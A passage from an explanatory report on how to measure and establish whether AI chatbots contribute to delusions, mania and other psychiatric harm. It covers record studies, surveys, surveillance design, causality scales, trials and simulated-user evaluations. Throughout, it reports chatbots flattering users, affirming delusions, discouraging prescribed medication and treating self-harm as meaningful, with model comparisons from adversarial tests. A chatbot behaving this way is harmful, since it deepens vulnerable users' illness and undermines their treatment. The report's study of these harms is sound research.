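Of the 28 patients in the first group, 18 were amplifier cases. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people early in a psychotic illness may be particularly vulnerable. That is plausible, but clinicians also take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years, and a new patient's family is looking for an explanation. Either could lead to more mentions of chatbots in the notes of first-episode patients.

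Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. About 57% of the study period fell after that release, so at a steady rate they would have documented about 16 cases in that time. The excess might be due to GPT-4o, but chatbot use and clinicians' awareness of it grew over the same months. Bergson and colleagues accept that their design cannot establish the cause.

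The 28 patients make up 0.013% of the 215,712. The paper says that this converges with OpenAI's estimates for psychosis and mania, 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages, but the figures aren't comparable. Vanderbilt's figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's user estimate covers one week. Vanderbilt's also counts what clinicians wrote down, while OpenAI's figures count signs detected in conversations. If 0.07% of 215,712 people showed such signs in one week, that would be 151 people, and the total over three years would be higher as others fell ill. Vanderbilt's 28 cases don't refute OpenAI's estimate either, because some patients don't use ChatGPT and others never mention it.

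The 0.013% is a share of patients receiving mental health care according to the results section, but a share of patients diagnosed with psychosis according to the discussion. The first description is almost certainly right, since a single medical centre is unlikely to have treated over 200,000 people with psychosis. The share among patients with psychosis must then be higher. If one in 20 of the patients had such a diagnosis (an invented figure), it would be about 0.26%.

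### The Danish study

Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents. The search covered more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients, written between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings they got from ChatGPT, such as "ChatGBT". Petrova (2026) describes the method in *AI and mental health*.

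The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read them independently and settled disagreements by discussion. They identified 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, including 11 whose delusions worsened. In six cases, the chatbot appeared to worsen suicidal thoughts or the patient asked it about ways to self-harm. Five patients with eating disorders used chatbots to fixate on calories. A few others had worsening mania or used a chatbot compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts.

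The researchers also looked for benefits. They found 32 patients who had used chatbots to understand their symptoms, for informal talk therapy or for company, and 20 who had used them for practical tasks. These numbers don't show whether chatbots do patients more harm than good, because a psychiatrist has much more reason to record that ChatGPT agreed with a patient's delusion than that it helped the patient plan their shopping.

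The Danish figure, 38 out of 54,000, covers several kinds of harm over nearly three years in people who were already psychiatric patients. It equals 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. For delusions alone, the Danish figure would be 0.02%.

Notes describing potentially harmful use became more common over the study period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the increase to growing awareness among staff. He thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg".

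### Why notes miss cases

Both studies could find a case only if someone had mentioned chatbots and someone had written it down. About 1 in 430 of the Danish patients had a note mentioning one. A 2026 Pew survey, cited in *The Parallel Consultation* (Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues, 2026), found that 49% of Americans use AI chatbots. Danish psychiatric patients may use them less than Americans do, but surely not 200 times less.

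The Vanderbilt records have the same gap. They include only 45 patients with psychosis who were identified as having used a chatbot, and use had worsened the illness in 28 of them, or 62%. Clinicians probably seldom mention chatbots in their notes unless the use looks like a problem, which would make 62% an overestimate of how often chatbots harm people with psychosis who use them.

Patients often don't volunteer that they use chatbots. Kahlon and colleagues describe a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in which 19.2% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and 63.3% of those users had told nobody. The users were more likely than other young people to have recently discussed their mental health with a doctor, so many probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and didn't.

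One case shows how easily a clinic can miss the connection to chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents brought her to an emergency department with grandiose delusions, hallucinations and total insomnia. The doctors learned about her chatbot use because her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages going back three months, in which the chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had been ill with a cold, so doctors who didn't know about the messages would have had other explanations to pursue.

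*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man already in a specialist programme for first-episode psychosis. After six weeks of treatment he had improved little, and his parents reported that he was becoming more secretive. He was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Even a specialist service may therefore need to ask about chatbot use more than once.

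### What clinicians report in surveys

Researchers can also ask clinicians what they have seen. The largest recent survey is in the American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. In April 2026, the association invited more than 22,000 American psychologists to take part, and 1,242 did. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, and 36% said patients were becoming dependent. But 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping skills.

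The 15% is a share of psychologists, not patients, so a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as one with ten. "Distorted thinking" also includes much milder problems than delusions. The association reports a completion rate of 6.3%, so the estimate could be badly biased. If psychologists who had seen such a case were three times as likely to respond as those who hadn't, the true share would be under 6%.

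A smaller survey by the Society of Digital Psychiatry is harder to interpret. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* reports that 31 of the 93 people who answered one question said they had treated someone whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by a chatbot. The published summary instead says these 31 people had encountered, directly or through a close colleague, someone who used AI for mental health purposes. That much broader description would include someone who asked a chatbot for a breathing exercise.

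Other surveys measure concern more than harm. The British Psychological Society polled 197 psychologists, counsellors and psychotherapists, and seven in ten were worried about clients using AI for mental health support. They also reported a 49% rise over 12 months in the number of patients using it (Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*). The rise may be real, but practitioners would probably also report a rise if they had begun asking patients about AI use.

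Individual clinicians' tallies can reveal more than a record search. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* mentions a Vanderbilt psychologist who reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. The record search found only four times that number across the whole medical centre in more than three years. She may see unusually many such patients, but the comparison also suggests that the search missed some.

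### Sentinel surveillance

Clinics can fix patchy notes by asking every patient the same questions. Doing this in every clinic in a country would be expensive and probably unreliable. Sentinel surveillance instead uses intensive, standardised case finding at a few chosen sites. Health authorities have long used it to track influenza.

Indonesia's network for severe respiratory infections, set up in 2013, is a useful model for choosing sites. The organisers started with 2,165 hospitals and shortlisted those that had already done similar surveillance acceptably. They grouped the shortlist into five regions, then compared hospitals using a checklist that included stability, feasibility, representativeness and the availability of data. In its guidance on influenza, the World Health Organization advises countries to start with one or a few sites and expand only if those work well, and it gives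 no ideal number.

A chatbot network should also choose its sites without regard to where people have already noticed cases. Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records after seeing more of these patients, so the centre may have had an unusually high number of cases by chance. A network of such centres would start with too high a rate, which would probably fall even if chatbots stayed the same.

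Steady ascertainment, where staff look for cases equally hard throughout, matters more than coverage. Suppose a quarter of the example service's episodes lead to treatment, or about 50 in three months under the old model. A small network covers 5% of the population and asks every patient about chatbots. A large network covers 50% but asks only 10% of its patients, until a newspaper article prompts staff to ask 20%.

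| Invented figures: cases found in three months, on average | Old model | Old model, after the article | New model, no article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, asks everyone | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Large network, asks some patients | 2.5 | 5 | 5 |

The large network's count doubles after the article, exactly as it would if the company had released the more dangerous model.

The US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System sends queries to insurers and healthcare organisations, which run them on their own claims and health records and send back the results. This works for medicines because pharmacy claims record who received a drug and when. Chatbot subscriptions are not billed to health insurance, so they leave no such record. The system could count admissions for psychosis, but it could not separate chatbot users from other patients unless someone had recorded their chatbot use in a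 form that a computer could search.

### Designing a network for chatbot harm

Three kinds of site would complement one another:

- **Early-psychosis services** assess people carefully and follow them for months. They would miss people with long-standing illness, who made up 11 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases.
- **Emergency departments** see people during the crisis, including those with mania, and can test for drugs. Staff have little time, so the questions must be short.
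- **Crisis lines** hear from relatives and from people who would never go to a clinic. Callers are often anonymous, so the network would have trouble recognising repeat callers and could not confirm a diagnosis.

A drug test can change the interpretation of a case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. Drugs had brought on his mania, but a chatbot had also appeared to reinforce his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. A network that recorded only the drugs or only the chatbot would have missed an important part of the case.

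Some clinicians already want to ask about chatbots routinely. *A new paper says mental health therapists should talk to patients…* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on a proposal that therapists ask about AI just as they ask about sleep, exercise and alcohol. *The AWARE (AI Use, Why, Attachment, Reality and Risk, and Effect on Functioning) Framework* (Hudon, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) provides questions on the five topics in its title, including whether AI has ever responded to the patient's beliefs differently from other people. Hudon and colleagues also point out that a note saying only "uses ChatGPT" is of little help, and they give a fuller example that records hours of use, purpose and any effect on beliefs, treatment decisions or work.

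The framework suits a long interview better than a count. Nobody has validated it, and Hudon and colleagues do not intend it as a screening test or expect clinicians to ask every patient all the questions. For surveillance, leaving the questions to a clinician's judgement would bring back the problem with ordinary notes. A sentinel site could instead ask everyone a short fixed set and keep the longer interview for patients whose answers raise concern:

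1. In the month before these problems began, did you use an AI chatbot? Which one?
2. How long did you spend on it on a typical day, and on the longest day?
3. Did you use it when you would normally have been asleep?
4. Did you discuss with it any ideas that other people doubted? How did it respond?
5. Do you still have the conversations?

Each question needs separate codes for "no", "not asked" and "unable to answer", because an ordinary record leaves all three blank. The network should publish the share of patients asked at each site every month, so that readers can tell whether cases are rising or staff are just asking more patients. Staff should repeat the questions after several weeks to find cases like the 19-year-old's, but count those cases separately. Otherwise services that follow patients for longer will seem to have more cases.

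South London and Maudsley, a mental health trust, has a project to find out how often its anonymised records mention chatbots. If the trust later began routinely asking patients about chatbot use, comparing their answers with the earlier notes would give a rough idea of how much had gone unrecorded.

The sites should put the same questions to patients without psychosis who are of similar age and come from the same area during the same months. If 12 of 30 patients with new psychosis had used a chatbot for several hours a day, the figure would mean little unless the sites also knew how common such use was among similar people without psychosis. People with depression or anxiety are easy to recruit in a mental health service, but chatbot use may be linked to those conditions too, so it would be useful to add patients with unrelated injuries, such as a broken wrist, from the same emergency department.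 Ideally the interviewer would not know which group a patient belonged to, though with acute psychosis this will often be impossible.

Vanderbilt's raters had only clinicians' notes, and Bergson and colleagues recommend that future studies include chat logs. A transcript can show what the chatbot wrote, when the belief first appeared and perhaps which model was responsible. But a person in the middle of a psychotic episode may be unable to give valid consent, and someone who is suspicious of the hospital will probably refuse. Staff could ask the patient or family not to delete any chats, then seek consent to read them once the patient has recovered. Refusing must not affect treatment. The patients who agree may differ from those who don't, so the network should report how many declined.

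Clinicians outside the network can still contribute. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots and risk of delusions*, Østergaard calls on them to publish reports of such cases, with their patients' consent.

### What two or three cases can show

The small network in the example finds an average of 2.5 cases in three months under the old model and five under the new one. Even under the old model, it would find five or more by chance in about one of every nine quarters. A quarter with three cases would suggest that 60 people nationwide had reached care, but the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 175. The network also misses people who never seek treatment, who account for three in four episodes.

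It is much better at describing cases. In a year it would collect about ten, each with a diagnosis made at the time, a psychiatric history and, where the patient agreed, the conversation. These could show that several people had the same unusual delusion, or that the trouble tended to start when someone turned on a memory feature. The Human Line Project's 185 accounts cover many more people but lack that kind of detail.

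### Estimating the cases that everyone missed

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Ecologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries a mark. If n₁ cases are on the first list, n₂ on the second and m on both, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

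Suppose a thorough search of every clinic finds 50 of the example service's 199 episodes under the old model. The company's screening of conversations, with human review, finds 80, and 20 people are on both lists. The company therefore found 20 of the clinics' 50 cases, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all cases, the total is 80 / 0.4, or 200. The two lists contain 110 different people, so about 90 are missing from both. Allowing for chance alone, the range for the total is roughly 140 to 250.

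This works only if being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other, and if staff match the lists correctly. Both assumptions could easily fail:

| Invented figures: 50 clinic cases, 80 company cases | People on both lists | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent lists, correct matching | 20 | 200 |
| Severe cases more likely to be on both lists | 32 | 125 |
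| Clinic patients less likely to be on the company's list | 10 | 400 |
| Staff miss a quarter of the true matches | 15 | 267 |

The problem in the second row is the most likely. Suppose 100 of the episodes are severe, and clinics find 45% of these while the company finds 70%. Of the 99 milder ones, clinics find 5% and the company finds 10%. The lists still contain about 50 and 80 people, and they are independent within each group. But nearly all the overlap comes from severe cases, so the estimate is more than a third below the true total. The estimate could instead be too high if people who get treatment early stop using the chatbot before they write anything that the company's classifier would flag.

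Matching is difficult because a clinic has a patient's name, while the company may have only an email address. With the patient's consent, a third party could compare coded identifiers without giving either side the other's list. Matching on age, town and date alone would produce many mistakes. Both lists must also use the same case definition and cover the same period. False cases on the company's list will rarely match a patient, so they inflate the estimate.

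The small sentinel network cannot use the method over three months. If it finds two or three cases and the company receives 12 voluntary reports, the expected overlap is about 0.15 people. Usually m will be zero and the formula will give no estimate. When m is one, the estimate will be about 30, far below the true 199.

A third list, such as reports from relatives, lets analysts test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than chance would predict and adjust for it. It does not help count people who are unlikely to appear on any list, such as someone who lives alone, avoids doctors and reveals little to the chatbot. When severe cases probably dominate every list, it is safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

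## Testing whether the chatbot contributed to the harm

Even if a clinic confirms that someone had delusions and conversation records show that the person talked to a chatbot for ten hours a day, that doesn't establish that the chatbot contributed to the delusions. The main rival explanation is reverse causation, in which mania or early psychosis drives the heavy use.

### How many cases illness alone could produce

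Some users of any large service will develop a psychotic disorder whatever the chatbot does. *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% confidence interval 22.0 to 31.7). The estimate includes mania and depression with psychosis, but not psychosis caused by drugs. At this background rate, the example service's 10 million users would have about 665 new cases every three months (between 550 and 793).

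If 15% of those 665 people became heavy users as they fell ill, that would account for all 100 of the heavy users' episodes under the old model. The high rate among heavy users would then be due entirely to illness changing how people use the chatbot.

Only 1% of users are heavy users, so without such a change we would expect about seven of the 665 to be heavy users. Illness would therefore have to make heavy use about 15 times as common. Nobody has measured this, and we can't estimate it from the Vanderbilt study because clinicians recorded chatbot use too inconsistently, but such an increase seems plausible during a manic episode. The required share could also be lower than 15%. Jongsma and colleagues counted only first episodes, so relapses would add to the 665, and rates varied greatly between studies. If the true number of new episodes were twice as high, 7.5% would be enough.

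Reverse causation is a weaker explanation for the increase after the new model's release. For it to account for 300 episodes among heavy users, 45% of the 665 would have to become heavy users, up from 15% in the previous quarter, although the illness has not changed. The new model might be better at holding the attention of people who are already ill, so the increase does not prove that the chatbot contributed to the harm, but it is better evidence than a rate that was high all along.

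Illness can also lead a person to use a chatbot more, and the chatbot can then make the illness worse. The 19-year-old whom Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe already believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission when he entered treatment, and his chatbot use grew afterwards. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, the chatbot then supported his fear that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him not to take his medication. He improved after switching to a long-acting injection, though he also had help to change his chatbot use and rebuild contact with other people. The chatbot probably didn't start his illness, but it may have prolonged it. Investigators therefore need to state whether they are asking if a chatbot started an illness, made it worse or led the person to refuse treatment, because the answers may differ.

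### Judging a single case

Drug safety specialists have standard ways to judge whether a medicine caused a particular person's reaction. The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), has four main categories:

- **Certain:** the timing is plausible, no other disease or drug can explain the event, it responded plausibly when the person stopped the drug, and it is a specific, objectively recognisable reaction. If necessary, it also returned when the person restarted the drug.
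- **Probable:** the timing is reasonable, other causes are unlikely, and the response to stopping makes clinical sense.
- **Possible:** the timing is reasonable, but another disease or drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a connection improbable, or another explanation is more likely.

Two further categories cover reports that await more information and reports that nobody can assess.

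The Naranjo scale, which researchers in Toronto published in 1981, assigns points to similar considerations. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver damage from drugs, gives the scale's ten questions and the rules for answering them. A total of 9 or more classifies an adverse drug reaction as definite, 5 to 8 as probable, 1 to 4 as possible, and 0 or less as doubtful.

Shah and Morrin describe a case of drug-induced mania that is a good test of both methods because the patient gave them his transcript. He had no psychiatric history. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, a liquid psilocybin preparation, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over the next six nights he slept about five hours in total. He talked at length to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) and came to believe that his brain had been perfected and that scientists should study it.

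The conversation in the transcript began after he took the drugs. ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, such as getting enough sleep and not leaving his job without a plan. But it mostly affirmed his beliefs, told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment", and, even after he had reached hospital, played down the possibility that he was manic.

The table applies the Naranjo scale to the question of whether ChatGPT caused the manic episode. "Don't know" always scores 0.

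| Question | Yes | No | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Published cases exist, but their causes are uncertain |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | +2 | −1 | 0 | It is unclear whether the long conversations or the first symptoms came first |
| Did it improve after stopping? | +1 | 0 | 0 | He also received medication and slept |
| Did it return after restarting? | +2 | −1 | 0 | Nobody tested this |
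| Could other causes explain it? | −1 | +2 | −1 | Several drugs and severe lack of sleep |
| Did it return with a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Was there a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Not applicable |
| Did severity change with the dose? | +1 | 0 | 0 | Unknown |
| Had the person reacted similarly before? | +1 | 0 | 0 | No earlier reaction recorded |
| Is there objective evidence of the event? | +1 | 0 | +1 | Clinicians observed the mania |

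The total is 0, or doubtful, but some of the answers are debatable. LiverTox's instructions allow a "yes" to the question about earlier reports if there are two detailed ones, which would raise the total to 1, or possible. The man had also used AI for several years at home and at work, so if exposure means any use at all, the episode clearly came after it, and the total could reach 3. Under the WHO-UMC system, "possible" is again the highest defensible category, and "unlikely" may be more accurate, since Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot "speculative".

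The evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his refusal of treatment is stronger, but this too is only a possible effect. In the emergency department he declined olanzapine, an antipsychotic, citing ChatGPT's advice as a reason, and the transcript shows that it had discouraged him from taking the drug. But people with mania often refuse medication because they don't think they are ill, and he refused olanzapine again several weeks later, after his care plan had restricted his chatbot use.

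His recovery doesn't help much either. The olanzapine, the sleeping tablets, the time since he last took drugs and the ward's ban on ChatGPT all overlapped. He kept recovering after he stopped taking olanzapine, which suggests that it wasn't the only reason he got better, but any of the others could have contributed.

### Why "possible" is often the most one can say

Even a much clearer case could not be rated "certain", the top category under the WHO-UMC rules. That rating requires an event that is specific and objectively recognisable, even if the event returns when the person restarts the drug. Delusions don't meet this requirement because they have many causes and no test can identify one that came from a chatbot.

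The Naranjo scale has a similar ceiling. Its questions about placebos and blood levels don't apply to chatbots. If this is the person's first episode and nobody has observed what happens when they resume using the chatbot, the highest possible score is 8, which the scale rates as "probable". To score 8, investigators would have to rule out every other cause, including a first episode of bipolar disorder or schizophrenia that was about to begin anyway.

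Restarting chatbot use would provide better evidence, but no doctor could ethically ask a patient who has recovered from psychosis to resume the conversations. Some patients resume on their own. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes the case of a 26-year-old woman whose delusions about communicating with a dead relative returned when she continued to use a chatbot. She had also stopped taking her medication, so she might have relapsed without the chatbot.

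Reviewers also disagree most about whether other causes could explain the event, which is the most important question here. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) compared Naranjo scores from a reviewer assisted by AI agents with scores from human experts for 1,562 drug-event pairs. On this question, the two sets of scores matched 85.4% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. The answer changes the total score by up to three points. In a study of suspected liver damage that LiverTox summarises, two reviewers using the Naranjo scale agreed in only 45% of 225 cases.

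Assessing single cases is still worthwhile, mainly because it makes reviewers write down the timing and other possible causes. A dated transcript can also show whether the user or the chatbot first raised an idea. If a chatbot invents a secret mission and the user later comes to believe in it, the chatbot has contributed to the content of the delusion, though the user might have developed a different delusion without it.

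### Comparing people with themselves

Studying groups of people allows better tests. In the 1990s, statisticians developed the self-controlled case series to study side effects of vaccines. It includes only people who had the event, and compares how often it happened while they were exposed with how often it happened the rest of the time. Because each person serves as their own control, characteristics that stay the same throughout, such as genes or a difficult childhood, cannot bias the comparison.

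Suppose 90 users had a delusional episode during one year, and each had four weeks of heavy use and 48 weeks of lighter use. If heavy use made no difference, about seven of the 90 episodes would begin in the heavy weeks. If 30 do, the rate in those weeks is six times as high:

relative rate = (30 ÷ 4) ÷ (60 ÷ 48) = 6

This would be strong evidence if the exposure were a vaccine, because a seizure cannot cause a vaccination that came before it. The evidence is weaker for a chatbot, because a delusional episode usually begins before anyone records it. A man may stop sleeping on Monday, talk to the chatbot all week, and see a doctor on Saturday. If the researchers date his illness from Saturday, his heavy use will appear to have come first, even though the illness began before it.

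They can reduce this error by asking patients and relatives when the first symptom appeared. Suppose the first symptom came before the heavy use in 20 of the 30 cases. Then only ten episodes began in the heavy weeks, and the relative rate falls to (10 ÷ 4) ÷ (80 ÷ 48), or 1.5, which could easily be due to chance. But this correction may go too far. If the chatbot turned a few sleepless nights into a severe episode, dating the episode from the first sleepless night would hide the chatbot's contribution.

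The method also can't correct for things that change over time, such as a bereavement or a week of drug use, which might lead to both an episode and long conversations with a chatbot. It also works poorly when the event changes later exposure, such as when a hospital takes away the patient's phone. It is more useful for studying an exposure that the user's illness can't influence, such as the date the company changed the model.

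### Releases, retirements and outages

A natural experiment is an event outside people's control that changes some people's exposure. Software companies often release a new model to some users before others, and if the company chooses the order at random, the release is a randomised experiment. A user's illness then can't affect which model they get, whereas it could have affected how long people talked to the chatbot in the MIT and OpenAI trial, because they decided that themselves.

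Suppose the example service gives the new model to a random half of its 100,000 heavy users and leaves the rest on the old one for three months:

| Invented figures, episodes in three months | Old model, 50,000 heavy users | New model, 50,000 heavy users |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 50 | 150 |
| Episodes treated at any clinic (a quarter) | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Episodes in voluntary reports (6%) | 3 | 9 |
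| Episodes treated in the small sentinel network | 0.6 | 1.9 |

Chance would almost never produce the difference in the first row, and would rarely produce the one in the second. But it would produce a split at least as uneven as 3 and 9 about one time in seven. A staggered release therefore also needs a good way to find cases. The people judging the cases should not know which model each user had.

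The company must classify people as heavy users based on their use before the release, and count them in their original group even if they switch. If volunteers or paying customers get the new model first, the groups may differ from the start. Releasing the model country by country is also weaker than a lottery, though analysts can subtract the change in countries still waiting from the change in countries that have the new model. This removes the effect of news coverage only if the coverage is similar in both sets of countries.

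Staggering a release is fairly easy to defend ethically, because it exposes fewer people than giving everyone the model at once. That defence fails if the company already has good reason to think the new model is more dangerous.

Retiring a model changes exposure in the other direction. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in 2026 (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, 2026). If the example service withdrew its new model and brought back the old one, new episodes among heavy users should fall from about 23 a week to about 8. The count must include only episodes that begin after the withdrawal, because existing delusions may last for months.

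Users attached to the retired model may be distressed by losing it, and some may move to another company's chatbot. Either could hide a benefit from retiring the model. Researchers who only observe a retirement do not add to the risk, but the company should warn users and offer support to those who relied on the model.

Outages come without warning and affect well and ill users alike, but they are too short for this purpose. The example service has about two new episodes a day under the old model, so losing the chatbot for a day could prevent only about two. An outage might reveal faster effects. For example, if heavy users had agreed to share sleep-tracker data, it could show whether they sleep longer when the chatbot is unavailable at night. No company should stage an outage for research, because some people may be relying on the chatbot during a crisis.

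### Randomising a safeguard

Researchers can randomly give some heavy users extra protection, which tests the chatbot's effect without giving anyone a more dangerous version. They might turn off memory between conversations, require a break after three hours, or use a model trained to question grand claims.

If the safeguard halved heavy users' risk under the old model, a trial would need about 47,000 people per arm by the formula used earlier, or nearly every heavy user the service has. Under the new model, where episodes are three times as common, about 15,600 per arm would be enough. Smaller companies would need to pool their results.

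The choice of safeguard determines what a positive result would mean. If a less flattering model reduces episodes while people talk to it for just as long, the old model's replies probably contributed. If a compulsory break reduces them, the benefit could come from more sleep, and the content of the replies might not matter. A trial that finds no benefit would not rule out that the chatbot contributed, because the safeguard may have been too weak.

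Withholding a safeguard from half the participants is acceptable only while there is real doubt about whether it works. Even measures that sound harmless can reasonably be doubted. A forced break, for example, could cut off a suicidal person in the middle of the night or send a manic person to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. Both groups should keep all existing protections, and an independent committee should be able to stop the trial.

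The researchers also need to count episodes the same way in both groups, preferably through clinics. A chatbot that questions unusual beliefs could look effective in the conversation records only because users hide those beliefs from it. It could also look harmful in the clinics' records if it leads more people to see a doctor. Following a random sample from each group with identical interviews would help with both problems.

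### Experiments on chatbot behaviour

Researchers can test whether a model reinforces delusions by playing the user themselves, which puts no one at risk. Nicholls and colleagues gave five models from 2024 and 2025 the same long conversation and compared what they wrote next. One of the researchers had written the user's side as "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually became convinced that reality was a computer simulation. An earlier ChatGPT model had written the replies.

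Each model received a test message after none of the conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. In one test message, Lee proposed to stop his psychiatric medication. The models produced 200 responses, and human raters scored 195 of them from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting the delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help.

| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
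|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score was 0.77 with no earlier conversation, 1.50 with part of the conversation, and 2.12 with all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became more protective as the conversation grew longer. A short test would have underestimated both how risky GPT-4o was and how protective the other two models were. The gap between the two groups of models is large enough to be convincing, but the study used one invented conversation and usually one response to each message, so the exact scores may not apply to other delusions.

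*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* covers many more kinds of user. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*. The researchers combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as seeking validation, to create 30 simulated users. A Claude model played each user in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 to 10.

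Concerning behaviour was most common with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. The simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, and a conversation ended once they succeeded, so the scores do not measure how often ordinary users would encounter such behaviour.

The most useful evidence about cause comes from an experiment on individual messages. The researchers found the first clearly concerning reply in a conversation, replaced it with a calmer one, and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average. When the researchers instead rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer, the chatbot's reply also improved. This second result gives some support to the rival explanation. If disturbed messages draw worse replies, a transcript full of flattery may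 be partly a result of the user's illness.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) tests for a similar effect with matched pairs of simulated conversations. The user is equally distressed in both, but only one includes a delusion. In one example, a model identified the danger and offered help in the conversation without the delusion, but treated self-harm as meaningful in the conversation with it.

Simulated users may not write like people who are really ill. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) therefore used 589 conversation histories from 18 of the people whose chat records the team had collected earlier. They gave each model a real conversation up to one of the user's messages, had it write the next reply, and used GPT-5.1 to check the reply for 16 behaviours. Then they returned to the original conversation and repeated the test at the user's next message.

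The original chatbots showed behaviours in the delusion category, such as endorsing a delusion, in 86.2% of the tests, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers picked conversations in which the original chatbot behaved badly. GPT-4o's rate when they ran it again on the same conversations was 50.3%, which is a fairer baseline. Longer histories again made replies worse. With 350 more messages of earlier conversation, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

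All these experiments test how models behave, so they don't show what happens to people. In DelusionEval, the user's next message was written in reply to the original chatbot, so nobody knows how the user would have reacted to a better reply. They might have reconsidered the belief, ignored the chatbot or switched to a different chatbot. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of simulated conversations based on Reddit posts, likewise warns that a fall in its score means less delusional language, not weaker delusions. The researchers also tested most of the models through interfaces for software developers, which can lack the memory features and safety systems of the consumer products.

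### Which findings would justify a causal claim

According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, the centre judges groups of similar reports by criteria that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965. They include how strong the association is, whether different studies find it, whether exposure came first, whether more exposure brings more harm, and whether an experiment supports it. Hill did not intend them as a checklist with a pass mark, and some count for much less than usual with chatbots. For example, a rise in harm with hours of use is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed, because the same pattern would appear if illness led people to use it more.

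The most convincing single finding would be a higher rate of episodes among heavy users randomly assigned the new model than among those assigned the old one, as judged by reviewers who did not know which model each person had. If the difference were too large to be chance and few people were missing from the count, it would justify saying that the new model causes more episodes than the old one. Tests showing that the new model also endorses delusions more often would help explain why, and a trial in which less flattering replies reduced episodes would support that explanation.

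Without a lottery, a causal claim would need several findings that reverse causation could not easily produce together:

- Episodes increase after the release in several countries that received the model on different dates, but not among similar users who still have the old model.
- The increase appears among people who were already heavy users before the release, and their first symptoms began after it.
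- Clinics that ask every patient the same questions find the increase, so news coverage cannot explain it.
- The new model reinforces delusions more than the old one in tests with long conversations.
- New episodes become less common after the company withdraws or changes the model.

Any one of these could mislead. Episodes might fall after a company withdraws a model because ill users have moved to a rival, and a model might do badly in tests without making anyone ill. If all five held, it would be hard to find another explanation that fitted. Published research on AI psychosis so far consists largely of individual cases, record searches and tests of models. This is enough to make it plausible that chatbots contribute to the harm, but not to measure how much.

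A good comparison between groups would also improve judgements about individuals. If the new model causes 200 of the 300 episodes among heavy users, a randomly chosen episode has a two in three chance of having been caused by it, even if the person's own history could support a rating no higher than "possible". The comparison would not show whether the old model caused any of the other 100. To find out, researchers would have to compare the old model's users with similar people who did not use a chatbot.

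## Setting alarms and deciding when to act

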